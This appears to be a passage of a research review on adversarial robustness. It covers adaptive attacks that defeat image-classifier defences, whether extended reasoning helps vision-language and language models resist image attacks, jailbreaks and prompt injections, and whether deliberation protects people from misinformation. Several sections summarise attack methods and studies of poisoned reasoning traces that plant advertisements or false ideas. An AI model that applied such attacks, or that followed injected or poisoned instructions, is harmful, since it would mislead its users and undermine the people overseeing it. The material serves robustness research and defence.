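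A defence can mask gradients and still have some effect. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) studied classifiers that fit a small network to each picture and then classify that network's parameters. The fitting loop weakened the gradients, but an adaptive attack still found harmful perturbations. The classifiers stayed much more accurate under that attack than conventional ones usually do. The remaining protection may be real, or a better attack may remove it.

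### What a fair test requires

Testing a defence with an adaptive attack is not enough if the attack is poor. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated 13 published defences that their developers had already tried to test adaptively. No single method worked on all 13, and the researchers concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated and that each defence needs an attack fitted to it.

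For a classifier with feedback, a fair test would include at least the following:

- **Gradients through every iteration.** If these vanish or explode, the attacker should try approximations, use fewer iterations, or average the gradients from several intermediate stages.
- **Averaging over randomness.** If the network behaves differently on each run, the attacker should average the gradient over many runs before each step.
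- **Attacks without gradients.** Some attacks use only the network's scores and others only its final labels. If one of these does better than a gradient attack, the gradient attack is probably failing.
- **Transfer from the network without its loop.** The attacker should include perturbations that failed to fool the simpler network but came close, because they may still fool the full one.
- **Checks on the attack itself.** Accuracy should fall as ε grows and reach zero when the attacker can change the picture without limit.

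The tester should count a picture as protected only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. Reporting the lowest average accuracy among several attacks can give a higher figure, because each attack may fool the network on different pictures. Even a careful test gives only an upper limit on the network's true accuracy under attack, since a better attack might find more errors.

### Nine defences re-tested

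In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine defences that do extra computation on each picture after training. Some alter the picture before classifying it, others alter the network's parameters or activity, and all use an iterative procedure. They did not test CNN-F or Predify, but these defences raise the same problems for an attacker.

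The table covers the eight defences that Croce and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8. The last column gives the same classifier's accuracy under attack without the defence, and the time is relative to that undefended classifier.

| What the defence does | Time | Reported accuracy | Re-tested accuracy | Without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the network's activity settle | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
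| Alters the picture to raise the loss for all classes | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Alters the picture to raise confidence in the first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Alters the picture until distorted copies get similar answers | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Alters the picture using a learned objective | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Alters the picture until a detector finds no attack | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
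| Alters the picture to restore natural structure | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Removes noise from the picture in steps | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Every defence did worse than its developers had reported, and four did slightly worse than the classifier they were meant to protect. Some of those differences are only a percentage point or two on about 1,000 pictures, so they are better evidence that the defences don't help than that they do harm. The defences helped only classifiers that had almost no resistance to begin with. The largest real gain, from 0 to 33.7 per cent, still left the network well below an ordinary adversarially trained one.

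The defence that makes the network more confident in its first answer couldn't have corrected any errors, because reinforcing a wrong answer doesn't make it right. Its apparent gain arose because the network became so confident almost everywhere that attacks relying on its scores had little to guide them. An attack that used only the final labels removed the whole gain.

The slowest defence's accuracy fell from 51.0 to 3.7 per cent when Croce and colleagues targeted its intermediate images as well as its final one. They averaged the gradients from all these stages so that the attack pushed every stage towards a mistake.

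Testing software also inflated the score of the defence that lets activity settle. One standard attack program returned the original picture whenever it failed to fool the classifier without the defence. Many of the supposed attacks were therefore clean pictures, and the defence scored 60.9 per cent. When Croce and colleagues replaced those clean pictures with the unsuccessful perturbed versions, it scored 52.2 per cent.

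Croce and colleagues still consider defences of this kind a promising research direction. But they found that these nine added little robustness, and that an evaluation designed for feedforward networks can greatly overstate how much a loop helps.

### Networks that settle to a fixed point

A deep equilibrium model replaces a stack of layers with one layer that it applies until its activity stops changing. It looks for a state z* that satisfies

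z* = f(z*; x)

where x is the picture and f is the layer. One might expect such a network to resist attack, because a stable system returns to its equilibrium after a small disturbance. But an attacker disturbs x, which remains in the equation, and so changes the equilibrium itself.

For example, suppose the layer halves its current state and adds the input at each step. If the input is 1, the state starts at 0 and moves through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 towards 2. If an attacker changes the input to 1.1, the state settles at 2.2 instead. The attack changes the state by 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two, and close to 0.2 after many. The system is stable, but the extra steps nearly double the attack's effect.

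Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, tested adversarially trained deep equilibrium models on CIFAR-10. Under the standard PGD attack, intermediate states were always more robust than the final one. Stopping early may have helped because less distortion had built up, but the attack also used gradients only from the final state. Yang and colleagues treated the result as a sign of gradient masking and designed attacks that use gradients from the intermediate states.

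Under these stronger attacks, the models were at least as robust as feedforward networks with a similar number of parameters. This is among the more favourable results for iterative networks, though the amount of computation may differ because an equilibrium model uses the same layer many times. Croce and colleagues got a less favourable result when they re-tested the related defence that lets activity settle to a stable point. Accuracy under attack was 52.2 per cent with the defence and 53.9 per cent without it.

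### Removing noise before classifying

Diffusion purification adds random noise to a picture and then uses a generative model to remove the noise in many steps. The noise should mask the attacker's faint pattern, and the model should then restore a natural-looking picture. The classifier receives only the restored version.

The defence closest to this approach, among those Croce and colleagues re-tested, removes noise in steps. Its developers' strongest attack had approximated the gradient through the cleaning process, although it could be calculated exactly. Croce and colleagues used the exact gradient, averaged over 200 random runs for each step of the attack, and accuracy fell from the reported 69.7 per cent to 33.7 per cent. Their attack took only ten steps, so a longer one might lower accuracy further.

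The same problem affects AI agents that look at web pages. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested diffusion purifiers on pictures of online shops. The best configuration kept 87.5 per cent accuracy on 60 attacked pages, compared with 90 per cent on clean ones, but the attacker didn't know about the defence. When the attacker knew about simpler defences, accuracy fell from 40.0 to 8.3 per cent with JPEG compression and from 39.6 to 12.1 per cent with added random noise.

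### Feedback compared with adversarial training

Adversarially trained feedforward networks set a high standard for these designs. In Croce and colleagues' tests, one such network kept 63 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8, with a single pass through its layers. CNN-F kept about 49 per cent at the same ε, under attacks that were probably too weak. The 14-point gap shows that better feedforward networks and training can add more than the 6 or 7 points that CNN-F gained from feedback and its associated training. It doesn't show that feedback is harmful, because CNN-F used a fairly small network.

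Adversarial training also accounted for most of the resistance in the iterative networks that did well. CNN-F reached 49 per cent only when combined with it, and Yang and colleagues' equilibrium models depended on it too. Predify, which didn't use it, made attacks only slightly harder. In Croce and colleagues' results, every defence that still scored above 40 per cent protected a classifier that was already robust.

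These results weaken the argument that feedback alone could explain people's resistance to adversarial pictures, but they don't rule out a role for it. The networks' feedback loops are much simpler than the cortex's, and CNN-F ran for only one or two iterations in its main tests. A better comparison would give a feedforward network and a recurrent one the same total computation and adversarial training.

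### Errors that persist in memory

A classifier with feedback processes each picture separately, so a successful attack affects only one answer. An agent that controls a robot usually carries information from one moment to the next, so a misleading picture may also corrupt its later estimates of its surroundings.

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in agents that use a world model, a learned simulation of how their surroundings change. At each step, the agent combines a new camera image with its memory of earlier ones, then uses the result to choose an action and predict what will happen. The study covered four agents on 20 simulated tasks, such as closing a window with a robot arm or balancing a pole on a cart. The attacks altered the camera images to disrupt the agent's actions, its estimate of how well it was doing, or its memory and predictions.

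On four of the tasks, they also varied when the attacks occurred. The table gives scores for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents in the main tests, averaged over five kinds of attack and values of ε from 0 to about 31. The highest possible score is 1.

| Pictures attacked | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.52 |
| First half of the task | 0.71 |
| Second half of the task | 0.78 |
| Every second picture | 0.74 |
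| Every fourth picture | 0.93 |
| Every sixth picture | 0.95 |

Adding random noise to every picture left a score of 0.91, so the damage came mainly from the design of the perturbations. Attacking the first half did more harm than attacking the second, although both involved the same number of pictures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that early attacks corrupt the agent's memory and continue to affect its decisions after the attack stops.

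Another possible explanation is that an early mistake can leave the robot in a bad position, such as lying on the ground, and it may need time to recover even if its memory is accurate. To separate the two effects, researchers could stop the attack halfway and replace the corrupted memory with an accurate one, without moving the robot. If performance recovered much faster than it did with the old memory, corrupted memory would be responsible for the difference.

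The results for occasional attacks suggest that such corruption needn't last. When three of every four pictures were clean, the agent performed almost normally, presumably because the clean pictures corrected its memory before the next attack. When only every second picture was clean, it recovered much less. JPEG compression and a smoothing filter restored part of the lost performance when the attacker didn't account for them, but much less when the attacker designed the perturbations to survive them.

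## Whether reasoning creates robustness or builds on what training supplied

Most of the protection in image classifiers with feedback came from adversarial training, and the feedback added little. The same may be true of reasoning models. Longer reasoning might make any model harder to fool, or it might help only a model whose training already lets it cope with attacked inputs. In the second case, developers couldn't replace robustness training with longer reasoning.

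### A puzzle about attacked pictures

Zaremba and colleagues also tested a version of o1 that accepts pictures. They used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers had altered, with an ε of 16, to fool Google's Bard chatbot. More reasoning improved the model's accuracy only slightly. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) puts the attack success rate at 46 per cent initially and 39 per cent at the highest level of reasoning. In many of Zaremba and colleagues' text experiments, the rate fell close to zero.

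This is puzzling because the picture attack was fairly weak. Its designers aimed it at a different model, whereas some of the text attacks used o1's own parameters. The picture tests were also the only ones in which Zaremba and colleagues used special prompts to focus the model on robustness. Even the 7-point improvement may have little to do with the attack, since more reasoning also improved accuracy on unaltered photographs.

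McDonald and colleagues think that the attack damages the model's representation of the picture, so the reasoning starts from bad information. Their example is an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. LLaVA-v1.5, a model without adversarial training, described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming. The researchers gave only this description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose the label "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. A model with extensive adversarial training described a black bird, possibly a duck. Claude chose "redshank", another bird, after reasoning a little about that description and "American coot" after reasoning more. Across the whole dataset, extra reasoning didn't help Claude when LLaVA-v1.5 supplied the descriptions.

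Under the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), extra computation helps more when the components of an attacked input are closer to what the model met in training. A defensive rule protects a model only if the model can still follow instructions while under attack. A model that has learned to read attacked pictures and, separately, to follow instructions may be able to do both at once, even if it has never practised that exact combination. The hypothesis predicts that models that are already robust will gain most from extra computation.

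### Adding a defensive instruction

To test this, McDonald and colleagues compared three related models that answer questions about pictures. LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA had a small amount (ε of 2), only in its image encoder, which converts a picture into a form the language model can use. Delta2-LLaVA had much more (ε of 8), in both the encoder and the later training on instructions. On four captioning and question-answering benchmarks under attack, the models averaged 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5, respectively.

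The researchers then showed each model a photograph of baseball players with a rude refusal to answer written across it. An attacker with access to the model's parameters altered the pixels, with an ε of 16, to make the model repeat that text. In half the tests, the prompt included an instruction to ignore any writing in the picture.

They measured robustness by the attacker's loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the attacker's target text. A loss near zero means the model is almost certain to write the text, and each increase of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7, so a higher loss is better for the defender. The table gives averages of two runs after 300 steps of the attacker's search.

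| Model | Adversarial training | Loss without the instruction | Loss with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA | Some | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

For Delta2-LLaVA, the instruction reduced the probability by a factor of about 6,000 (for a typical token, if the loss is an average over the text). But the attack was already failing at a loss of 12.4, so the instruction only increased the margin by which it failed.

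The result also depended on the researchers having already written a correct description of the picture at the start of the model's reply. The loss measured whether the model would add the attacker's text after it. Without that opening, the instruction had little effect on any of the models. With random words as the opening, it raised Delta2-LLaVA's loss only from 11.3 to 12.3. McDonald and colleagues argue that a correct opening lets a model satisfy the instruction by stopping. This fits their hypothesis, but a model in ordinary use would have to produce the correct description itself while under attack.

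### Repeating the right answer

Another experiment used a crude form of extra computation. The models had to name the colour, shape or texture of an object in each of four pictures, while an attacker altered the pixels to get a particular wrong answer. The defensive text gave the correct description and told the model to trust it if it conflicted with the picture. The researchers included this description up to five times and counted the steps the attacker needed.

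| Model and ε | No defensive text | Description given once | Description given five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5, 64 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA, 64 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA, 64 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5, 16 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA, 16 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |

Delta2-LLaVA isn't in the table for an ε of 16 because the attacker never succeeded within the 100-step limit. At an ε of 64, it gained far more than the other models, as the hypothesis predicts. However, most of the gain came from giving the description once, which added information as well as computation because it told the model the right answer. The further increase from 50.8 to 63.2 steps is uncertain, with standard errors of 8 to 10 steps. A second version of the experiment gives better evidence that repetition helped this model, since the number of steps rose from 39.7 with one description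 to 61.1 with five. Random words in place of the description had a much smaller and less regular effect.

Successful attacks on Delta2-LLaVA also changed what the pictures showed. The attacker had to give a football a visibly cube-like shape to make the model label it a cube. This makes it less clear that the original answer is still correct, as with the altered animals that Gaziv and colleagues showed to people.

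### Reasoning about the picture before answering

McDonald and colleagues then returned to Attack-Bard and had the three models choose among 30 labels for each picture, either immediately or after describing the picture and reasoning about it. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Model | Clean, immediate | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, immediate | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
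| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On attacked pictures, the gain from reasoning was statistically significant at the researchers' strict threshold (p < 0.01) for the two adversarially trained models but not for LLaVA-v1.5. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the gains of 11 points for Delta2-LLaVA and 6.5 for LLaVA-v1.5 differ by only nine pictures out of 200, which could easily be due to chance.

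Compared with clean pictures, attacked pictures lowered LLaVA-v1.5's accuracy by 31.5 percentage points without reasoning and 37.5 with it. FARE-LLaVA lost 5.5 points either way, and Delta2-LLaVA lost almost nothing. Reasoning made every model more accurate but didn't reduce the damage from the attack in any of them. Adversarial training had removed most of that damage, after which reasoning helped with attacked pictures about as much as with clean ones. These results fit the idea that reasoning builds on training, but they give no sign that it adds a separate defence.

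The researchers also tested a model trained to reason at length, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B. They adversarially trained its image encoder and used budget forcing to set the length of its reasoning traces. Averaged over 30 runs, thousands of reasoning tokens significantly improved the modified model's accuracy on Attack-Bard but barely improved the original's. On a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the modified model mentioned the snout 28 times in a trace of 2,048 tokens. The original mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent, and gave the wrong answer.

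This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the two versions differed only in how their encoders were trained. But greater robustness didn't always bring larger gains from reasoning. Encoders trained with an ε of 4 had higher accuracy on attacked pictures before any real reasoning, yet gained less from reasoning than some encoders trained with a larger ε. McDonald and colleagues suggest that the training had already produced most of the possible improvement. If so, more robust encoders may gain more from reasoning only while there is room to improve.

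### Model size, attack strength and the language decoder

McDonald and colleagues found little sign that larger models can use reasoning to compensate for a damaged representation. They tested two large models that had no adversarial training and had to choose among 1,000 labels. With reasoning, accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 27.0 to 27.5 per cent for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and from 13.0 to 18.0 per cent for Qwen-2.5-VL-72B. Neither gain was significant at their threshold.

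Model size may still affect robustness through training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) found that larger language models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training, but that they need fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training.

Attack strength is harder to rule out as an explanation. When McDonald and colleagues lowered ε from 64 to 16, the full defensive text made an attacker on FARE-LLaVA take 8.4 extra steps instead of 2.5. They think this is because smaller changes leave the picture closer to the training data, but smaller changes also weaken the attack. The proportional benefit hardly changed, at 45 and 37 per cent. Attack strength can't explain the Attack-Bard results, though, because every model received the same pictures.

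An attacker might also target the reasoning itself. In *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) found that reasoning gave three models only a modest defence against existing picture attacks, and that an attack designed to bypass the reasoning worked much better. McDonald and colleagues tested the modified InternVL on fixed pictures made for other systems, so the model's gains might shrink against an attack of this kind.

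The decoder, the part of the model that produces the text, may matter as well as the image encoder. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered 200 photographs to try to make one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mention a coconut. At each stage of processing, they checked where "coconut" ranked among the model's roughly 152,000 possible tokens. Just after the encoder, it ranked an average of 5,724 places higher than normal in the pictures where the attack later worked and 3,619 places higher in those where it failed. By the decoder's last layer, it was still 3,754 places higher than normal in the first group, but 1,580 places lower than normal in the second. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the decoder largely determines whether an attack succeeds.

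If so, a model could sometimes recover from a corrupted representation without a robust encoder. But the encoder's output already differed between the two groups. The researchers also only observed the rankings, and didn't intervene in the decoder to see whether the outcome changed. They used one model and one target word, and didn't vary how long the model reasoned.

### Whether text attacks show the same dependence

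Most text attacks consist of ordinary words, which a language model has seen in training. The hypothesis therefore predicts that longer reasoning can help against them without adversarial training, as it did for o1. It is harder for the hypothesis to explain why more reasoning also usually helped o1 against soft tokens, which can be very unlike any real word. Either o1 could follow instructions on inputs very far from its training data, or the hypothesis needs a looser definition of which inputs are close to that data.

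For safety rules, the relevant training may be deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall its rules and reason about them. *Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared levels of reasoning in several families of models. It tested 520 harmful requests using a jailbreak that exploits a model's ability to recognise harmful content.

| Model | Attack success without reasoning | Attack success with reasoning |
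|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.7% | Low effort 91.2%, medium 6.9%, high 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | Low effort 33.7%, medium and high about 51.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 98.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 43.5% | 95.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed between 93.7 and 96.2 per cent at every setting. But it wrote only about 120 reasoning tokens at every effort level, so this is weak evidence about the effect of longer reasoning.

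Hoang and colleagues credit deliberative alignment for the resistance of the GPT-OSS models, whose reasoning traces contained safety rules that weren't in the prompt. This is plausible, but the model families differ in many other ways, and the researchers didn't train one model with and without the method. GPT-5 also became more vulnerable when its effort rose from low to medium. The attack's success rate against GPT-5 without reasoning matches the one reported for GPT-5 Chat, a separate model, so the initial fall to 33.7 per cent may partly reflect a difference between models. The attack also wasn't well suited to GPT-5, since a variant succeeded 66.0 per cent of the time in the low-effort tests.

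In another experiment in the same study, the researchers changed the training of Llama-3.1-8B to make it worse at judging whether content was harmful, and the attack's success rate fell from 81.1 to 24.4 per cent. When they made the model better at this, the rate rose to 90.3 per cent. In the other three models, worse judgement lowered the rate by only 1 to 3 percentage points, and better judgement raised it by 2 to 12. These tests didn't involve extended reasoning, but they suggest why reasoning might help one model and harm another. A model can use its knowledge of what is harmful either to refuse or to produce the content this attack is meant to elicit, and more reasoning could strengthen either response.

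Two other studies suggest that more reasoning effort still helps OpenAI's models, but by very different amounts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on harmful requests that it had to piece together from a long text. The model responded safely 27.0 per cent of the time at low effort, 64.6 at medium and 80.4 at high. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), researchers trained a language model to write prompt injections and used it against GPT-5.6-Terra. Single attempts succeeded 19.4, 18.3 and 17.6 per cent of the time at low, medium and high effort. The researchers didn't retrain the attacker for each level, so even this small benefit might disappear against one that adapted.

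Reasoning doesn't always help a model recognise an attack. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), several models did worse at detecting attacks with a little reasoning than with none, on a score that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms.

Training can also introduce a weakness that reasoning doesn't remove. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes models trained on reasoning traces that an attacker had altered. One attack, which made a model insert advertisements, worked about 80 per cent of the time whatever the reasoning budget. Another taught a model a false idea. Its success fell by 12 per cent as the budget rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but the flawed reasoning returned at 4,096 tokens and above. More reasoning improved the models' performance on ordinary tasks throughout, even when it left the planted fault in place.

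### Reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts

In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families on 35 tests. On average, attacks succeeded 42.5 per cent of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5 per cent against the others. Differences on some individual tests were much larger, in both directions. The reasoning models rarely produced web code that could attack a visitor's browser (4.4 per cent, against 33.1 per cent for the others), but they were about twice as vulnerable to an automated jailbreak generator (63.0 against 30.8 per cent).

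The direction of the effect could also change from one model family to another. The jailbreak generator succeeded against DeepSeek's non-reasoning model 3.7 per cent of the time and its reasoning model 81.5 per cent, while in the Llama family the rate fell from 48.1 to 25.9 per cent. Such reversals are easier to explain if reasoning's effect on robustness depends on training than if it is fixed, but the models in each pair also differed in other ways. The Qwen pair compared a coding model with a general reasoning model, and the Llama pair compared a model with 70 billion parameters with one that NVIDIA had modified and reduced to 49 billion. The jailbreak generator category also contained only one of the 35 tests.

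Even when reasoning makes a jailbreak less likely to work, it may make a successful one more harmful. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) treats harm as depending on both how often a model complies and how much usable detail it gives. On one existing attack, the reasoning model o1 complied with 59.2 per cent of harmful requests and GPT-4o with 69.4 per cent. Reasoning models complied less often in nearly all of these comparisons, but on one attack Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ complied with 68.2 per cent of requests and its non-reasoning counterpart with 7.8 per cent.

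The researchers then asked judges which of two harmful answers was worse and more specific. Counting a draw as half a win, human judges chose o1's answer over GPT-4o's about 63 per cent of the time. For QwQ and its counterpart, the figure was about 51 per cent, or nearly even. A drop in compliance from 69.4 to 59.2 per cent would reduce total harm only if the average harm per successful answer rose by less than about 17 per cent. The judges' choices show which answers were worse but not by how much, so we can't tell from them whether total harm rose or fell.

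### A test that varies training and reasoning together

To settle the question, researchers could make four versions of one base model, with no adversarial training, a little, a moderate amount and a lot. All four should receive the same total amount of training, so that they differ only in how many attacked inputs that training included. The researchers would then run each version at four reasoning budgets and search for a new attack on each of the 16 combinations. The attacker should have access to the parameters and target the whole process, including the reasoning trace and the final answer.

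For pictures, the researchers should measure the smallest perturbation size, ε, that fools the model. If reasoning creates robustness by itself, ε should grow with the reasoning budget even in the version without adversarial training. If reasoning only builds on training, ε should grow in the other three versions but hardly at all in that one. Equal growth in all four would mean that training and reasoning contribute independently.

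Attack success rates would be harder to compare. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent is larger in percentage points than a fall from 20 to 5 per cent, but it removes only a quarter of the successful attacks, while the smaller fall removes three quarters. The researchers should also record accuracy on clean inputs at every reasoning budget, because reasoning can improve a model's answers generally without reducing the damage from an attack.

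Text has no equivalent of ε, so the researchers could count the attempts an adaptive attacker needs for each success. They would also need to vary training on attacked inputs separately from training on safety rules. A model might fail because it doesn't recognise a disguised request or because it hasn't learned the rule that forbids it, and longer reasoning may help with only one of these problems.

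## Whether deliberation protects people from misinformation, scams and persuasion

People make slightly more mistakes judging news headlines when they have only a few seconds than when they can take their time. But in five experiments, people who searched the web to check a false story became more likely to believe it. AI systems have also talked people into conspiracy theories about as effectively as they have talked people out of them. As with vision-language models, the benefit of extra thought seems to depend on the evidence available.

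### Two accounts of why people are fooled

Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive responses from slower deliberation, which takes effort and can override them. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, compare two accounts of how deliberation affects readers of false news. On the classical account, people believe false stories because they don't stop to think. They accept a headline because it feels right, although they would have realized it was implausible if they had thought a little more.

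The other account is a form of motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants to reach. On this account, people use deliberation to protect beliefs that matter to their identity. Given extra time, a Democrat would think of reasons to believe a false story that flatters the party and find fault with a true story that embarrasses it.

If the classical account is right, people given more time to think should accept fewer false headlines, whichever party the headlines favour. If the motivated account is right, extra time should lead them to believe more of the headlines that suit their politics and fewer of the rest, whether or not the headlines are true.

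### Headlines judged in a hurry

Bago and colleagues tested these predictions on 1,012 people recruited online. Each person judged 16 real headlines from social media, half true and half false, with equal numbers favouring Republicans and Democrats. About 600 people answered twice. They had seven seconds to give their first answer, the average time people in a pilot had taken to read a headline, and had to remember a pattern of five dots while they answered. They then saw the headline again and could change their answer, with no dots to remember and no time limit. The other 400 or so answered once, without restrictions.

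People accepted fewer false headlines in their second answers than in their first, and about as many true ones. The researchers' estimates imply that reconsidering cut the odds of accepting a false headline by about a third, so someone who had accepted 30 per cent of them would then accept about 23 per cent. A preliminary test on 623 people, with politically neutral headlines, gave a similar result.

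People also rated headlines that suited their politics as more accurate, but this preference was equally strong in both answers. The estimated change was 0.004 on a log-odds scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.17, so the experiment rules out a large change but not a small one. Contrary to what the motivated account predicts, people who answered only once, without restrictions, were more willing to accept true headlines that favoured the other party than people who were answering in a hurry.

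Being asked a second time may lead people to change their answers whether or not they have thought any harder. People who answered only once, without being rushed, also told true from false better than people did in their hurried first answers, which reduces this concern. But a hasty answer can persist. On neutral headlines and those that went against people's politics, second answers were less accurate than the answers of people who were never rushed.

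Someone who calls every headline false will never fall for a false one but will also reject every true one, so accepting fewer false headlines doesn't by itself show that a person is better at spotting them. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) therefore measured discrimination, which is how well people tell true headlines from false ones, separately from response bias, which is their general tendency to answer "true" or "false". They showed 760 Americans 16 true and 16 false headlines. About half the participants had six seconds per headline, slightly less than the typical 6.9 seconds in a pilot, and the rest had unlimited time.

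People judged 72.7 per cent of headlines correctly without the time limit and 69.6 per cent with it. Their discrimination score, on which zero means guessing, fell from 1.44 to 1.17 under the time limit. They leaned towards answering "false" about as much in both conditions, and the time limit made them less accurate on both true and false headlines.

Extra time improved people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones but barely changed their systematic biases. Their preference for headlines that suited their politics was equally strong in both conditions. They also had a strong tendency to believe headlines they thought they had seen before, and this tendency was slightly stronger when they had unlimited time. People may therefore still be more likely to believe a false story they have seen several times, however long they consider it.

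For *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) sent news items to the phones of 110 people three times a day for two weeks. The items were real news, but an AI model had inserted false information into some of them. On randomly chosen occasions, people had only seven seconds to read the item, but they always had unlimited time to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5. The reading limit raised the ratings of false items by 0.22 points and did not significantly change the ratings of true ones. The gap between the ratings of true and false items shrank by about a quarter, from 1.09 to 0.82 points.

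This limit restricted reading time but not thinking time, so lost information could explain the result, as with masked pictures. People who had seven seconds with a news item may have missed the detail that would have made them suspicious, and they could not have recovered it by thinking longer afterward. The deadlines in the other two experiments were also close to normal reading times, so some mistakes that look like failures to think may have happened because people didn't finish reading the headline.

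The false headlines in these experiments came mostly from social media, where a story succeeds if it catches the attention of people scrolling past. The experiments therefore measure how well deliberation works against deceptions designed for quick readers. A writer who expected readers to stop and think would presumably write something different.

### Whether people reason their way to what they already believe

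The best-known evidence for motivated reasoning comes from a study that compared different people and did not vary how long they had to think. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) showed 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented experiment, which for some participants tested a skin cream. Suppose that 200 people who used the cream got better and 70 got worse, while among people who didn't use it, 100 got better and 20 got worse. The cream seems to do harm, because only 74 per cent of users improved, compared with 83 per cent of the others. But someone who noticed only the large number of users who improved would conclude that it works. The researchers chose their numbers so that the obvious shortcuts would give the wrong answer, and 59 per cent of all participants got it wrong.

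Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime had gone up or down in cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. People did better when the correct answer suited their politics. The researchers had also measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it contradicted them. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps had a margin of error of 16 points.

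Kahan and colleagues attribute this to when people stop thinking. A first glance at the table suggests the wrong answer. Numerate people who dislike that answer keep working and discover the right one, while those who like it see no reason to continue. The second group stops too early rather than reasoning its way into a falsehood. Numeracy improved people's answers when they welcomed the correct one and made little difference when they didn't. Greater numeracy therefore widened the gap between the two sides without making either much less accurate.

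The finding about numerate people has not held up well. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson, Andersson and colleagues repeated the experiment with high statistical power and a plan registered in advance, but did not reproduce the finding. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration policy. They reported a motivated-numeracy effect but no evidence that highly numerate people were more polarised.

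People may be more likely to follow their politics when the right answer is hard to see. In a conference poster, *Motivated Numeracy*, Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) report that people's first conclusions about numerical data matched their ideology, and that this bias dropped significantly when the researchers simplified the problem. Taking time to make a problem clearer might therefore reduce the bias, even if thinking longer about the original version doesn't.

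For headlines, the experiments that directly varied thinking time favour the classical account. People lean towards news that suits them, but longer thought didn't reliably make them lean further. Sultan and colleagues found one hint that it might. Without a time limit, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more partisan, and this pattern was no longer clear under time pressure. But the difference between the two conditions could have been due to chance.

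### Checking a story can make it more believable

Searching online to evaluate misinformation can make people more likely to believe it, even though a search can bring in evidence that a reader who only thinks about a headline doesn't have. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found this in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They asked Americans to judge popular news articles, most published within the previous two or three days, and told some participants to search online for help. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and an article counted as false or misleading if that was their most common verdict.

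The table gives the change in the share of people who rated an article as true, in percentage points.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, with or without a search | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people, before and after a search | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. As experiment 2, but 3 to 6 months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As experiment 2, but only articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
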